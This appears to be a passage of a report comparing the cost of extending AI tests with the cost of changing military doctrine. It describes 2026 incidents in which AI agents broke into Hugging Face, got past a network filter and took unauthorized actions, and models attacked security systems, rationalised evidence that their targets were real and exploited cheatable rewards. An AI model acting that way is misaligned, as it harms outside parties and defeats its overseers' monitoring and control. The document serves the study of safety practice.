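Some wartime changes are much faster. Ukraine's Delta system combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors for commanders. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes how Delta's developers added features such as automated target recognition while units were fighting, and delivered updates "in days rather than months". Early laser-guided bombs, by contrast, spent years in limited trials or niche roles after they became technically workable, partly because American doctrine adapted slowly.

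Delta is an imperfect counterexample because the part that changed so quickly was software. New software can reach a ship in a day, but the crew still needs time to practise with it. Kreps warns that new military tools are arriving faster than the doctrine and training for using them. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians. The ship's combat system had worked as designed, but the crew misread ambiguous signals under stress, which Kreps connects to insufficient preparation.

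A change that involves no software can also be quick if it affects only one or two of the seven headings. Admiral Nimitz's order to switch off the torpedoes' magnetic feature required no new equipment and almost no training.

Preparing for drones affects all seven headings. The U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* (2026) describes an attempt to replace the "traditional years-long process" by giving soldiers new drones first and letting their experience guide the manuals. The Army updated its main operations manual in March 2025, telling units to protect themselves against constant observation. In March 2026, four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it was still finalising its guidance on the tactical use of small drones.

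### Comparing the two

AI developers can extend a test far more cheaply than an army can change its doctrine, so they have less excuse for leaving out conditions they already know about. The table compares the two costs, using the previous section's example of adding failing tools to a benchmark of 100 tasks for five models.

| | Extending an AI test | Changing doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| First cost | About $80,000, or $20,000 without a comparison with people | Staff time for the manual, and over $1 billion if a division needs a new network |
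| Cost of each repeat | About $4,600 in computing, or $250,000 at $100 a run | $150–340 million for a very large exercise |
| Time | Days or weeks | Six weeks to 300 days for a joint manual, and up to 13 years to get the doctrine about right |
| Reversibility | Evaluators can drop the new tasks and keep the old scores | The army can withdraw the manual, but habits and equipment remain |
| Who must agree | Usually the evaluation team and whoever pays for it | The services, commands and Joint Staff, and Congress for the money |

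For the planned cost of Defender 2020, evaluators could pay for 4,250 extensions at $80,000 each.

The contrast is misleading, though, because an extended test only shows whether a system fails, while a change of doctrine is meant to prevent the failure. Armed forces can sometimes look for faults with few resources too, as Lockwood's torpedo trials showed. It would be fairer to compare an AI test with a trial like those, and a developer's response to a bad result with a change of doctrine.

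### A developer's own doctrine

A test result can't prevent harm unless people act on it. Somebody needs the authority to delay a release, engineers need time to work on the fault, and managers have to accept the lost income. A developer's release rules, staffing decisions and incentives make up its doctrine. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed theirs in 2026, and their accounts of the changes give some idea of the cost.

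#### OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. A larger training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

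OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no dollar figure. It says monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the model use being monitored. At that rate, a developer that spent $100 million a year running the models it monitored would pay another $20 million for monitoring, which is 250 times the sample bill for extending a test.

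When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI's new rules also give staff 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune (2026) describes this pause as automatic, but OpenAI's own wording leaves it to the staff, who may hesitate to stop an expensive training run.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company will also revise its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards. After the first round of changes, another agent got past a network filter, and OpenAI announced a broader pause in September.

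#### Anthropic

Anthropic's largest reassignment of staff came before it knew about the security breaches it disclosed in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the reassignment to early April, when the company decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. Most had done so by early summer.

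If each engineer was paid $500,000 a year, three months of this work would have cost about $19 million. Anthropic would have paid these engineers anyway, so what it really gave up was the products they would otherwise have built, which could be worth more or less than $19 million.

In April, Anthropic also froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them. After the incidents, it paused its riskier training environments again for several weeks and asked outside testers of its less protected models to follow new security rules. A developer's rules may therefore work only if other organisations agree to them.

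#### From a finding to a repair

Anthropic's account shows how findings can fail to prevent harm. Its automated monitors flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer. The company also thinks two faults in its models contributed to the July incidents. The models may have explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in reports on earlier models. It may have tried and failed to correct them, since a developer can find a fault without knowing how to remove it.

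OpenAI acted quickly when its internal tests of Astra in early August could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. The Preparedness Framework had defined the critical level in advance, so staff didn't have to argue about whether the result mattered. The Hugging Face attack a few weeks earlier probably also made the decision easier.

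OpenAI also built a test based on that attack. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and recorded whether they tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI published the results less than two months after the attack, which supports the claim that developers can quickly add a known condition to their tests. The problem may not be solved, however, because Astra did attack outside targets in some of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises.

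Commercial pressure may weaken such responses. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Axios notes that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will allow enough time before moving ahead, and lists four people in ethics or safety roles who had recently left OpenAI. They may have left for unrelated reasons, but people with less experience or standing may find it harder to insist on a delay.

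### When an extension pays for itself

A developer can include the chance of a response when deciding whether a test is worth its cost. Let $q$ be the chance that the test reveals a fault, $a$ the chance that the developer acts on the finding, $L$ the loss avoided if it does, and $C$ the cost of the test. The expected net benefit is

$$q\,a\,L - C.$$

Suppose an extension costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of revealing a fault, and that the developer would act on the finding half the time, avoiding a $2 million loss when it does. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 × $2 million = $100,000, twice the cost. If the developer would act only 20% of the time, the benefit falls to $40,000, which is less than the cost. The break-even point is 25%.

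This calculation leaves out the cost of the repair, $F$. Including it makes the net benefit $q\,a\,(L-F) - C$. Even with a 50% chance of action, the extension loses money once the repair costs more than $1 million. After the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, it is easy to imagine a repair costing that much.

Testing is easier to justify when the test can be reused. If the repair is cheap and running the same test on the next model costs only $10,000, two rounds cost $60,000. Even if the developer acts on only one finding in five, the expected benefit is $80,000, which exceeds the cost, as long as the second model is as likely as the first to have an undiscovered fault.

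Developers may also undervalue a test because other people suffer most of the harm. If customers and outsiders bear 80% of the $2 million loss in the original example, the developer's expected benefit from the test is only $20,000. The developer would save money by skipping the test, even though its total expected benefit is twice its cost. Legal liability or a regulator's requirement could change that decision.

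A developer that often ignores its test findings might gain more from acting on them more often than from running more tests. In the example, raising the chance of action from 20% to 50% adds $60,000 to the expected benefit of each test, or $600,000 across ten similar tests. The developer could raise that chance by setting release limits before it sees the results and keeping some engineers free for repairs. If it has recorded which past findings led to a change, it can see how much it could improve.

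With the same 10% and 50% chances, a $150 million exercise would have to avoid a loss of more than $3 billion to pay for itself through fault-finding alone. But exercises also train soldiers and reassure allies, and they can prevent larger losses than that in a war.

### How much excuse remains

Cost is a poor excuse for a large developer not to test a known condition it could safely simulate. Over three months, at the assumed salary, the engineers Anthropic reassigned would have cost more than 200 times as much as the sample extension. A small company with a narrow product has a better excuse, because $80,000 may be a large share of its budget. Cost is also a better excuse when evaluators can't reproduce a condition without endangering outsiders, or would have to observe real users for months.

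The argument is much weaker for fixing faults than for finding them. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their practices within weeks or months, far faster than the US Army rewrote its doctrine after Vietnam, but the changes were expensive and the results are still uncertain. Developers have little excuse for not knowing about a fault when the test is cheap, but fixing it can still be expensive.

A developer that can't fix a fault can usually postpone the release or remove the tool that makes the fault dangerous, whereas an army can't postpone a war that its enemy has started. Developers who fear losing customers to a rival may feel they have no choice either, but they can still decide how much of that risk to accept.
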